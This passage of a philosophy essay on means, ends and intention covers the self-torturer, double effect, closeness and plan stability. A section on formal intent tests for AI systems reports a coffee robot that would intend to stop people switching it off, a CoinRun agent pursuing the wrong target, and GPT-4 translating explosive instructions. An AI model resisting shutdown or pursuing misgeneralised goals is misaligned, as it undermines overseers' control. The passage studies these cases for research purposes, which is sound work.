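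Elson then gives a version of the self-torturer with exact utilities. Each turn of the dial adds 5 units of utility from money, while the pain grows by about a third.

| Setting | Utility of money | Disutility of pain | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

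Going from 9 to 10 adds about 4.3 units of pain, which is less than the 5 units she gains. Going from 10 to 11 adds 5.8, so she should stop at 10.

Real preferences are not this exact, so Elson compares the puzzle to the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but if this were true of every grain, five grains would be a heap. In the same way, one more turn always seems worth the money, but this can't be true of every turn. The best setting lies somewhere in a middle range, although nobody can say where, and there may be no definite answer. The self-torturer should simply pick a setting in that range, as Buridan's ass should have picked a pile of hay.

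Both sides therefore advise her to turn the dial for a while and then stop, and neither gives an exact setting. They disagree about whether a best setting exists, and so about whether Barry may take the money. If each turn hurts slightly more, Elson's answer seems better. The small size of the increase doesn't justify taking the money, because the same kind of reasoning leads to the five-grain heap. However, Elson's model assumes that she can subtract pain from money to get a single total, and anyone who ranks the settings by such a total has transitive preferences. That assumption is harder to accept when she can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. Elson admits that he has not solved that version, since pain is bad only because of how it feels.

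*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether the ends in these examples are vague. Less pain is always better, so avoiding it is a matter of degree, and we don't need a blurred line between acceptable and unacceptable pain. It also seems strange to write a book aiming for some vague level of sufficiency. If most ends are like this, "enough" usually reflects a balance between several ends, as Schmidtz thought, rather than a limit within any one of them.

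According to White (2017), the most common solution is for the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. Michael Bratman supports this with an argument that Mayr (2023) discusses in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*. If she planned to stop at 25 and is tempted to continue, she may reasonably expect that if she did, she would go all the way to 1,000. Tenenbaum asks why she should believe this, since she might stop at 30. Mayr replies that a serious risk of not stopping is enough reason to keep to the plan. White finds both the planning solution and Tenenbaum and Raffman's incomplete. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, suggests that turning the dial might always satisfy her preferences better and yet sometimes not be what she ought to do.

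### How good is good enough?

Chrisoula Andreou agrees with Tenenbaum that the self-torturer can't maximise and that her preferences may be rational. But in *Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably over Time* (2023), Andreou argues that an acceptable stopping point must be more than satisfactory. If the self-torturer finds her life satisfactory at setting 0 and would find it great at setting 20, it seems irrational for her to stay at 0. Andreou proposes that when, for every option, there is another that the person prefers, she should choose one that falls clearly within the best category available. If the categories are "satisfactory" and "great", she needs a great option, but if they are only "bad" and "terrible", a bad one is acceptable.

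In his reply, *Rational Powers in Interaction*, Tenenbaum (2023) accepts such categories for a single end, such as having a good meal. He doubts that they apply to money and pain taken together, because he can't see what the overall judgement would be based on. On his view, the self-torturer first revises her ends, for example to making a significant amount of money with only a little pain, and then chooses a setting that achieves both. But this leaves Andreou's example unanswered. If the self-torturer revises her ends so modestly that setting 0 satisfies them, Tenenbaum's theory gives no grounds for criticising her, though she herself would think her life much better at setting 20.

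Andreou also discusses Tenenbaum's example of Larry, who can't rank being a professional footballer against being a stay-at-home father. Larry spends $200 on a ball and a net, then changes his mind ten minutes later, wasting the money. Tenenbaum thinks Larry isn't irrational unless he changes his mind so often that he damages his finances. Andreou thinks Larry has made a mistake even if he can easily afford the loss, because he could have had either life without the waste.

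She also doubts that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A writer who never gets round to her book may be frittering away her life, and she may be doing so on a particular afternoon. Tenenbaum replies that frittering away a life is like killing someone, which nobody has done if the victim survives. If the writer later finishes the book, she was not frittering away her life that afternoon.

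### Can "do enough" guide anyone?

Mayr wants to read *War and Peace* during a beach holiday, but every time he could read, he would rather swim. He will be irrational if he ends the holiday without reading it, but Tenenbaum's theory never requires him to read at any particular moment, so Mayr asks how the principle of sufficient means can guide what he does. Tenenbaum answers with a skydiver at the open door of a plane. She needs a little time to collect herself, but if she waits too long, the crew will close the door. She has to jump soon enough, but no theory could specify the exact moment.

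The skydiver example shows that "soon enough" can guide action. Mayr's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a writer procrastinates for weeks, then adopts a strict schedule and finishes a good book. Tenenbaum holds that the writer pursued the book rationally throughout, since he succeeded through his own competent efforts. Mayr points out that during those weeks the writer couldn't know whether he was complying with the principle, because that depended on what he did later. Tenenbaum accepts that people who expect to put things off should adopt policies such as writing 2,000 words a week. But if the writer should have adopted such a policy in the first week, it is odd to say that he did nothing wrong by waiting.

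In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, John Brunero questions Tenenbaum's principle that someone is irrational if they have an end but knowingly take no sufficient means to it. He imagines Patty, who chairs a philosophy department and wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. The only means she knows to be sufficient is blackmail, which she refuses to use. She lobbies committee members instead, without knowing whether this will work. She doesn't seem irrational. Tenenbaum answers that Patty's end is *trying* to get a hire, and lobbying is sufficient for that.

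Brunero objects that this excuses too much. In another version of the case, Patty could get the hire by collecting some paperwork from the mathematics building, but she has a phobia of the building and lobbies the committee instead. If unwillingness is enough to change her end from getting the hire to trying to get it, she is as rational as the Patty who refuses to blackmail anyone. Tenenbaum replies that it depends on how the phobia affects her. If going there is so unpleasant that she adopts avoiding the building as an end, he accepts that she may be instrumentally rational, and thinks any theory should allow this. If she is acting against her own judgement of what she should do, he is less sure how his theory accounts for it.

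Brunero also thinks the theory applies too late. Someone may intend to swim in a race tomorrow and know that he must register today, yet not intend to register. He seems irrational even if he has done nothing yet about the race. Tenenbaum replies that if the swimmer has turned down a party because of the race, he is already pursuing it. If he has done nothing, the fault may lie in his beliefs about what he will do rather than in his practical reasoning.

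Tenenbaum's account of trying also bears on how much someone should do when success is uncertain. He holds that, other things being equal, a rational person who is trying to do something will choose the way that is more likely to succeed. If the baker isn't sure that her cake will turn out well, she is only trying to bake one, and another check makes success more likely. So if checking takes no time or effort and affects none of her other ends, then on Tenenbaum's theory too, she should check again.

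## Side effects and costs outside the goal

Stolen cocoa makes as good a cake as bought cocoa, so the baker's end gives her no reason to buy cocoa rather than steal it from her neighbour. To find out whether an end ever limits how people pursue it, we first need to separate what they do for its sake from what merely happens along the way. Baking heats the kitchen, but the baker isn't aiming at a hot kitchen. The heat is a side effect, a result of an action that is neither the action's end nor a means to that end.

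### Two bombers

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the American philosopher Michael Bratman compared two pilots who both want to win a war by weakening the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried about this a great deal, but has concluded that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs the deaths.

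Bratman holds that Terror Bomber intends to kill the children as a means to victory, whereas Strategic Bomber only expects to kill them. In the passage quoted in Di Nucci's *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Bratman does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills them *intentionally*. On this view, people can do something intentionally without intending it.

If the same children die in both raids, we need some way to tell what each pilot intends. Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* summarises three marks of an intention that Bratman describes. One is that an intention raises the further problem of how to carry it out. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, perhaps by choosing an hour when they will be in class, whereas Strategic Bomber only has to work out how to destroy the plant.

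An intention also rules out plans that conflict with it. Suppose a troop movement would help the war effort but alarm the enemy into evacuating the school. Terror Bomber can't rationally order the movement while still intending to kill the children there. Strategic Bomber can, because evacuating the school would not stop him from destroying the plant.

Finally, an intention guides effort. If the children move to a shelter across town, Terror Bomber will change course to follow them, but Strategic Bomber will not.

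None of these tests depends on how the pilots feel. Terror Bomber may hate what he is doing, and a colder Strategic Bomber might not care about the children at all. The tests also show that Strategic Bomber's end determines little about how he treats the school. He can warn the teachers without giving up his end, as long as the warning doesn't alert the plant's defenders, but his end gives him no reason to warn them.

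### Pumping for the wages

The same tests apply to a variation on Anscombe's man at the pump. In Peet's version, a billionaire pays Ben to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben then discovers a family is inside. He doesn't want to kill anyone, but he won't be paid if he stops, so he carries on and they die. Ben doesn't need to find a way to make sure they die. If he could fill the house with gas and still let them live, he would. So he does not seem to intend their deaths, although he clearly killed them intentionally.

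Peet points out that two plausible assumptions together imply that Ben does intend to kill the family. The first is that someone who rationally decides to do something intends to do it. The second is that someone who seriously considers a known result of an action, and decides to act anyway, has also decided to bring about that result. Peet's solution is that intentions can be comparative. Ben intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, but he does not intend to kill them *rather than let them live*.

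In *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, Rozeboom (2015) instead gives up the first assumption. He describes a father who can't both go to a job interview and collect his child from school. The father decides to go to the interview but, because the choice makes him uncomfortable, treats leaving the child at school as something he predicts rather than decides. Rozeboom argues that the father has not fully settled what to do, since settling it means becoming willing to bear the costs. He concludes that decisions should include the costs people foresee. Intentions can be narrower, because people give an option an end when they consider it, and then intend to take the option for the sake of that end.

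Rozeboom's account seems simpler, since it does not require every intention to contain a hidden comparison. But on either account, Ben has chosen to accept the deaths, and he can't excuse himself by pointing out that the deaths did not help him earn his wages.

Means-end coherence does not require people to intend side effects, even unavoidable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dentist who intends to remove a tooth and believes she can't do so without causing pain. She can be coherent without intending the pain, because she can expect to remove the tooth without intending to cause pain. However, she would be incoherent if she didn't intend to use her instruments.

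### The doctrine of double effect

Bratman says at the end of the passage, reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, that he was mainly interested in the psychology of the two pilots. Many moral philosophers have thought that Strategic Bomber's raid could be permissible and Terror Bomber's could not. The usual explanation is the doctrine of double effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, this is the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong.

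The doctrine is traditionally credited to Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life. In 1949, Joseph Mangan set out four conditions for an action with a good effect and a bad one:

- the action is in itself good or at least indifferent,
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one,
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and
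- there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Terror Bomber fails the second and third conditions. Strategic Bomber meets them, but he may still fail the fourth, so calling a death a side effect is never enough to justify it. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she intends only to relieve the pain. (Philosophers often cite the use of opioids for dying patients as a case of double effect, but specialists in palliative care agree that these drugs, properly used, rarely depress breathing and can't be expected to hasten death.)

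In the Catholic tradition, the ban on killing innocent people as a means is absolute. In *War and Massacre*, Nagel describes the general view that there are limits on what people may do even for a worthwhile end, and even when keeping to those limits has very bad consequences. A milder version of double effect requires only a stronger justification for harm as a means than for harm as a side effect. The limit does not come from the end in either version. Bombing the school would serve Terror Bomber's goal of victory, but the doctrine still forbids it.

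Di Nucci doubts that double effect explains the difference between the pilots. Suppose both believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy and that destroying the plant would too. Then Terror Bomber could have chosen an equally effective and far less terrible aim, and his fault was choosing the worse one. If only Terror Bomber believes that killing children works, then for all we know Strategic Bomber would also have attacked the school if he had believed it. Di Nucci also reports that his experiments found no evidence that people see a moral difference between the pilots.

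The first half of this argument has a gap. Di Nucci supports it with the principle that people should not choose a method that kills many children when an equally good method kills nobody. But in Bratman's case, bombing the plant also kills the children. If both pilots would drop the same bombs on the same two buildings, the less terrible aim doesn't spare anyone. Terror Bomber's choice of aim then reflects badly on his reasoning, but it is harder to see why it makes his raid impermissible. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, writing about double effect in general, thinks that an intention to harm can reveal a fault in someone's reasoning but doesn't make an otherwise permissible action wrong.

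### How close is too close?

Double effect depends on separating what people intend from what they merely foresee, but a clever enough description can make almost any harm look merely foreseen. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to look dead for long enough to demoralise the enemy, not to actually be dead. If so, perhaps he does not intend to kill anyone. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness.

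Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, argues that killing the civilians is one of Terror Bomber's means. Something has to make them look dead, and he has chosen to do it by killing them rather than, for example, by using holograms. *Plans and their Accomplishment* makes the same argument but warns that it does not work for more sophisticated cases.

In one such case, from Mark Johnston, an enemy leader is hiding in a fortress where he can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. He will surrender if the screens show that they have. His opponents detonate the weapons over small towns. The explosions change the screens, and the deaths contribute nothing to his surrender. Unlike Terror Bomber, who kills people to make them look dead, Johnston's attackers could achieve their end even if everyone in the towns somehow survived.

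Delaney rejects adding a rule that anyone who makes something appear true, and foresees that doing so will make it true, counts as intending it. Delaney objects that the rule's only purpose is to get the right moral answer. If we classify an action's effects as intended because we have already decided the action is wrong, we can't use that classification to explain why it is wrong.

Delaney prefers the British philosopher Philippa Foot's idea that some effects are too close to the means for anyone to intend the means without intending the effect. For example, two safe-crackers are trapped in a vault, and a fat man is blocking its only source of air. They decide to dismember him. It would be absurd for them to say they intended to cut him up but not to kill him. In the same way, someone who rationally intends to detonate a nuclear weapon over a town must also intend to kill the people in it.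 Delaney admits that nobody has found a precise standard for closeness. Without one, the idea gives a clear answer in the vault case but little guidance about Strategic Bomber, whose bombs are also certain to kill the children next door.

Warren Quinn replied instead by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and whether they are harmed partly as a result. The harm itself need not be useful. The safe-crackers meet this test because they need to do something to the fat man's body. Johnston's attackers may meet it too, since they need to target a place with people in it. Strategic Bomber does not, because he doesn't need the children to be involved.

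Quinn distinguishes harming people by using them from harming them as a side effect. This avoids disputes about whether a death is part of the plan, but the first category also includes some admirable actions. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade uses his own body to shield his friends, and a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation deliberately exposes the patient to a risk of death. If these actions are permissible, as most people think, it can't be because the harm is only a side effect. Quinn holds that harming people by using them is not always wrong, but needs a greater benefit to justify it than harming them as a side effect does.

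### The chairman and the environment

Moral opinions may also affect which results people describe as intentional. In a 2003 experiment, the American philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Of the people given this story, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Others were given the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23 per cent of them said that he had helped it intentionally.

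The chairman's goal and his indifference are the same in both stories. In 2018, as part of the replication project Many Labs 2, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with several thousand people in many countries and found the same asymmetry.

If people call a harm intentional because they disapprove of it, they can't then argue that it was wrong because it was intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the danger with two people who each divert a runaway trolley towards one worker, the first to save five other workers and the second to save a rare wildflower. Many people may feel that only the second person intended the worker's death. But diverting the trolley would have saved the five workers or the flower even if the side track had been empty, so the death wasn't a means in either case.

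The chairman experiment does less damage to double effect than it first seems, because participants judged what he did intentionally, whereas the doctrine concerns what people intend. As Peet reports, Knobe also found that in similar cases, most people who say that someone brought about a harm intentionally do not say that the person intended it. Ordinary speech therefore gives some support to Bratman's distinction between doing something intentionally and intending it.

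### What would make another action just as good?

A definition of intention that doesn't refer to right and wrong would avoid this circularity. Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed one in *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (2015). They represented each choice as an influence diagram, which shows a decision, its effects and what the agent values. They inferred the agent's intentions by comparing what happens with what would have happened otherwise. They used this model to explain people's judgements about what an agent intended and whether the action was permissible in old and new versions of the trolley problem.

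*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for AI systems as well as people. Roughly, an agent intends to cause a result by an action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same result. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £10,000, the garage is worth £4,000 to Bob, and he would give £500 to spare Alice's car. Burning the garage is then worth £5,500 to him.

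| What Bob is guaranteed if he doesn't light the fire | Value of not lighting it | At least as good as £5,500? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £0 | No |
| The insurance money | £10,000 | Yes |
| The destruction of Alice's car | −£500 | No |

Bob intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if something else were going to destroy it.

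People can also act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look generous and to reduce her taxes. Suppose each of these is worth 10 to her and the donation costs her 12. Giving is then worth 18. Keeping her money would be worth 10 if she could still have one of the benefits, and 20 if she could still have two. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of results that would make not giving at least as good as giving if she could have them either way. Any two of the benefits form such a set, so Alice intends all three. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend to, because she doesn't care about it and it belongs to none of these sets.

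The definition also allows for side effects that the agent welcomes. If Bob disliked Alice and would enjoy losing her car to the fire, he still wouldn't intend to destroy it as long as he wouldn't have lit the match if he already had the insurance money. He would intend to destroy it only if its destruction were worth more than £4,000 to him, because he would then sacrifice the garage for it even if he already had the money.

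The general condition is that

expected utility of the action taken ≤ expected utility of some alternative, with the chosen results fixed as the action would have made them,

where no smaller set of results would be enough. Ward and colleagues apply the condition only to the circumstances in which the action makes a difference. For example, a video app may recommend addictive videos to increase the time people spend watching. If someone falls asleep with the app open, the watching time goes up whatever the app recommends, so the app does not intentionally cause that extra time. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had the opposite result, because it could count the best outcome as intended even when the agent had no influence over it.

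Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause a result only if the decision affects the result and the result affects something the agent values. In Johnston's puzzle, the deaths in the towns have no effect on the screens, which leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that attackers who care only about the surrender don't intend the deaths. The definition doesn't support Foot's idea of closeness.

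Results that an agent brings about as means count as intended. To fetch coffee, a robot may have to buy beans, operate the coffee machine and stop people from switching the robot off. Each of these is intended, because the robot could skip any of them if someone guaranteed the result.

### Testing the definition on AI systems

Observers usually can't inspect what an AI system values or believes. Ward and colleagues therefore suggest fixing a result in advance and checking whether the system behaves differently. They prove that this test agrees with their definition for a system that always makes the best choice, even when its surroundings change, and that changes its behaviour only when doing so is strictly better.

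In the video game CoinRun, other researchers trained a system to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the system, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Systems trained with coins in many places changed course to get the coin, so Ward and colleagues conclude that these systems intended to get it.

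Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. In another version, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once the user had.

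The test can mislead. In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But besides guaranteeing that he had the knowledge, the added sentence named the explosive, which may have alerted GPT-4 to what the instructions were for, or led it to give avoiding harm more weight against being helpful. The test is reliable only if the intervention changes the result in question and nothing else that matters to the system.

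Knowing what someone intended may not be enough to decide who is to blame. Criminal law also recognises oblique intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone intends. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, discusses someone who destroys a plane in flight to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths don't help him get the money, but they are almost certain, so he obliquely intends to murder them. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that a narrow definition can label unacceptable outcomes as unintended side effects, and adds oblique intent to two formal definitions of the kind that Kleiman-Weiner helped to develop. Ward and colleagues leave out oblique intent because they want to identify an agent's reasons for acting.

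### Necessity and proportionality

In the ethics of self-defence and war, two conditions apply to both intended and unintended harm. Necessity requires people to use the least harmful means that will achieve their end. Proportionality requires that the harm not be excessive relative to the good at stake.

In discussing self-defence, Aquinas says that a defensive act can be unlawful if it is "out of proportion to the end", but he explains this as using more violence than necessary. He applied the same rule to medicine, though here the excess also harms someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that he may have been warning against taking killing as the goal, which would lead a person to fight more viciously than self-defence requires.

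Suppose Strategic Bomber can destroy the plant by day, when he can aim precisely and will kill 4 civilians, or by night, when he will kill 12. Either raid is sure to succeed. In one version of the case, the plant is working at full capacity and destroying it would save 20 civilians. In the other, it has almost run out of materials and destroying it would save only 3. For simplicity, suppose the harm is proportionate if the raid saves more civilians than it kills.

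| | Plant at full capacity (saves 20) | Plant nearly idle (saves 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Day raid (kills 4)** | Necessary and proportionate | Necessary but not proportionate |
| **Night raid (kills 12)** | Proportionate but not necessary | Neither |

When the plant is at full capacity, the night raid saves more people than it kills, but it kills 8 people whom the day raid would spare. When the plant is nearly idle, the day raid is still the least harmful way to destroy it, but destroying it is not worth 4 lives, so Strategic Bomber should leave it alone. In real wars the comparison is much harder, because the benefit is usually a military advantage rather than a known number of lives saved.

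The two conditions are harder to separate when some means are more reliable than others. Suppose the day raid has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the busy plant, while the night raid is still certain to succeed. The day raid saves 14 lives on average and the night raid saves 20. The night raid saves 6 more people but kills 8 more, so the extra harm is not worthwhile. If the day raid had a 50 per cent chance, the night raid would save 10 more and kill 8 more, and Strategic Bomber could argue that it was necessary. To decide whether a less harmful means is effective enough, we have to ask whether the extra harm of the more harmful one is proportionate to the extra good it does.

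A less harmful means may also be more dangerous for the person using it. The American political theorist Michael Walzer argues that those who cause harm as a side effect must accept some additional risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. If flying by day adds a one-in-ten chance of losing a crew of seven, the crew's added expected loss is 0.7 of a life, and eight civilians are spared. The rules of war that the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes also require attackers to take all feasible precautions and, unless circumstances do not permit, to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians. Philosophers describe the Strategic Bomber case without mentioning a warning. If a warning would have emptied the school and still let him destroy the plant, he did not need to bomb without one, even if he never intended to hurt anyone.

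Both conditions rely partly on the end to limit the means. The end determines which means are effective, and its importance determines how much harm is too much. But the harm counts against the raid because of the people it would kill. If nobody lived near the plant, both conditions would allow the heaviest bombs available.

### Burning houses to roast pork

The American philosopher John Dewey thought it was a mistake to value an end separately from everything else that the means would bring about. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he illustrated this with a comic story by the English essayist Charles Lamb. A house burns down by accident with pigs inside. The owners touch the roasted pigs, lick their burned fingers and discover that roast pork is delicious. After that, whenever they want pork, they build a house, put pigs in it and burn it down.

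Dewey says that if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means, burning down a house to roast a pig would not be absurd, since the owners wanted roast pork and got it. The method is absurd only when we compare the pork with the loss of the house and with other ways of cooking a pig. He makes the same objection to the maxim that the end justifies the means. Every action has many results, and people who rely on the maxim pick out the one they want and treat it as the only one.

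Dewey also thought that ends come from experience of what actions lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes his example of a newborn who at first cries from hunger with no end in view. The baby begins to cry in order to be fed only after noticing that crying brings food. An adult's ends can change in the same way. If burning houses were the only way to roast pork, sensible people would give up roast pork as an end.

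The story is compatible with pork having value of its own, though. Suppose a roast is worth £20 to someone for its taste and a house is worth £50,000. He can value the roast entirely for its own sake and still see that burning the house to get it would be ridiculous. Dewey is right that people should evaluate all the results of an action together, but this explains the absurdity by the value of the house rather than by a limit within the goal of having roast pork.

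An end by itself excludes methods that would defeat it. Someone who wants to roast pigs can't use a fire so hot that it turns them to ash. An end also excludes methods that would not count as achieving it. A chess player who wants to win can't do so by moving the pieces while her opponent is out of the room, and a baker who wants to bake a cake herself can't buy one, though she could if she only wanted to have a cake.

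Most of the other limits on how an agent pursues an end come from outside that end, and not all of them come from the agent's other ends. If a man burns down his own house to roast pork for dinner, we can criticise him by pointing to his need for somewhere to sleep. If he burns down his neighbour's house, the objection is the neighbour's loss, and on a view like Raz's it applies even if the man cares only about pork. If all reasons are instead based on desires, he has a reason to spare the house only if sparing it serves something he wants. On either view, his desire for pork will not stop him. Some AI researchers have therefore proposed impact penalties, which are terms in a system's objective that lower its score for unwanted changes to the world.

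## When the means should be dropped: intentions and plans over time

An end limits how long people pursue it more than it limits how they pursue it. If a man burns down houses to roast pork, his desire for pork gives him no reason to burn down another once he has eaten his fill. People also lose their reason to take the means if the end becomes impossible, as when a baker's oven breaks and he can no longer bake.

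The effect of giving up an end is less certain. If reasons come from what people want, a baker who stops wanting the cake no longer has a reason to go to the shop. If they come from what is of value, as Raz holds, the baker still has her reason, because her friend would still enjoy the cake. She has lost only the intention that made it incoherent to stay at home.

Any of these changes could happen at any time, so she might try to check before every step whether the trip still makes sense. But that much checking would slow her down, and she probably wouldn't reach the shop before it closed.

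### Why people plan ahead

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. One reason is that deliberating takes time, and they may have little of it when they have to act. Another is that they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later activities.

Plans can serve these purposes while leaving many details undecided. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. His plan raises that question, and his other plans rule out some answers. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he is meeting an old friend then. He can take a cab or a bus afterwards, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

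Means-end coherence requires an agent to settle only as much of a plan as he believes he needs to settle now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a new student who intends to earn a doctorate and knows that she will eventually have to intend to submit the final paperwork. She can be coherent without intending it yet, if she trusts that she will intend it when the time comes.

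A plan is of little use if its owner keeps reconsidering it, but some new information should lead them to do so. Someone who learns that they can't carry out a plan must reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they can't do. Someone who learns of a further advantage of the plan normally doesn't need to. The difficult cases lie between these. Bratman imagines deciding to go to the theatre rather than a piano concert, then finding at the theatre that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them.

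Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report of a person's judgement, based on what they know so far. On that view, nothing favours the theatre once the facts have changed. Bratman objects that reconsidering takes time and can disrupt other plans the person has already fitted around the theatre. If the concert would be only slightly better, the person may do best not to reconsider.

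People can't tell whether another plan would be much better without thinking about it, so they mostly rely on habits. Suppose the baker's plans meet 100 small surprises in a year. Reconsidering a plan loses her 3 units of value, and in 20 of the 100 cases it would lead her to a new plan that is better by 10 units.

| Habit | Times she reconsiders | Better plans found | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
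| Always reconsider | 100 | 20 | 200 − 300 = −100 |
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconsider only after large surprises | 30 | 15 | 150 − 90 = 60 |

The last habit is the best of the three, although it makes her miss five better plans that would each have been worth the trouble of finding. Bratman holds that she acts reasonably even in those five cases, because she is following a reasonable habit. Such habits also make people easier to rely on. If you know your friend doesn't cancel lunch whenever something comes up, you will be more willing to arrange lunch with her.

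Bratman makes an exception: the baker should reconsider if it is obvious to her that changing a plan would be worth the trouble and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement. Refusing because sticking to plans is generally a useful habit would resemble what J. J. C. Smart, in criticising rule utilitarianism, called "rule-worship".

### A plan whose reason runs out early

A puzzle by Gregory Kavka, in Edward McClennen's version, challenges that exception. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. A machine will check that you have the intention and are capable of acting on it. The toxin would make you ill but wouldn't kill you. By the afternoon you will know whether you have the money, and drinking the toxin won't change whether you have it.

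Intending to drink is therefore a means to the money, but drinking is not. When the afternoon comes, you have no reason to drink, so Bratman thinks that a rational person would refuse. If you are rational, the machine will detect at midnight that you don't intend to drink, and you won't be paid. McClennen replies that you should form the intention and then stick to it, since people with a policy of doing so would get the money. He thinks Bratman's own appeal to the benefits of coordination supports this, because you would be coordinating with your later self.

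Bratman's answer seems right for someone who already has the money and must decide whether to drink from the glass. But he suggests that it may not apply to the design of artificial planners. A designer can choose whichever rule for reconsidering plans works best in the long run, without having to justify the rule again each time it applies. So a designer could have good reason to build a planner that sometimes carries out a plan after the reason for it has gone.

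### Can an intention create a reason?

In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) argues that intending to do something is not a reason to do it, though it can seem to be one because people are right to stick to many of their plans. Suppose you have no reason for or against doing something, and you decide to do it. If your intention were a reason, it would be the only one, so you ought now to do it. But it is implausible that just deciding to do something can make it true that you ought to do it. Broome calls this the bootstrapping objection, in honour of Bratman, who raised it earlier.

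The objection also applies to means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Whether he ought to intend the killing depends on how we state the requirement of means-end coherence.

- *Narrow scope:* if you intend an end, and believe you will achieve it only if you intend the means, you must intend the means.
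- *Wide scope:* you must either give up the end, give up that belief, or intend the means.

If "must" here implies "ought", the narrow-scope requirement means that the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival. The wide-scope requirement, which Broome defends, means only that he ought to do one of three things, one of which is to give up the goal of staying in power.

Suppose the baker has intended all afternoon to bake a cake. She knows that to bake it she has to intend to go to the shop, but she doesn't intend to go, and at five o'clock she gives up her intention to bake. On both readings, she was incoherent until five and can now stay at home. On the wide-scope reading, giving up the intention to bake is a way of doing what coherence required. On the narrow-scope reading, the requirement has stopped applying to her, much as a seat-belt rule for drivers stops applying to someone who gets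 out of the car. The wide-scope reading fits better with the common thought that she has put something right by giving up the intention. Neither reading gives her a reason to keep an end she no longer wants.

People who can't change their minds are a problem for the wide-scope reading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains, if the ruler can't give up his ambition or his belief, he can comply only by intending the killing. If people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, then he ought to intend it after all. One could reject that principle, which the case of Professor Procrastinate had already made doubtful, but rejecting it would be a serious drawback for someone who accepts it on other grounds.

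Niko Kolodny asks why anyone should care about coherence as such. People can become coherent by changing their attitudes for the worse as easily as for the better, so he doubts that a disposition to be coherent makes them more likely to do what they have reason to do. On his account, when we tell someone she is being irrational, we only point out what she already believes she has reason to do. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan treats Raz's attack on instrumental rationality as a special case of such wider doubts about coherence.

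On Kolodny's account, we can criticise some decisions to drop a goal that both readings allow. The baker follows her own judgement if she gives up the cake because she no longer thinks it worth baking. But if she still thinks she ought to bake it and gives it up because the sofa is comfortable, she acts against her judgement, even though her means and ends now fit together.

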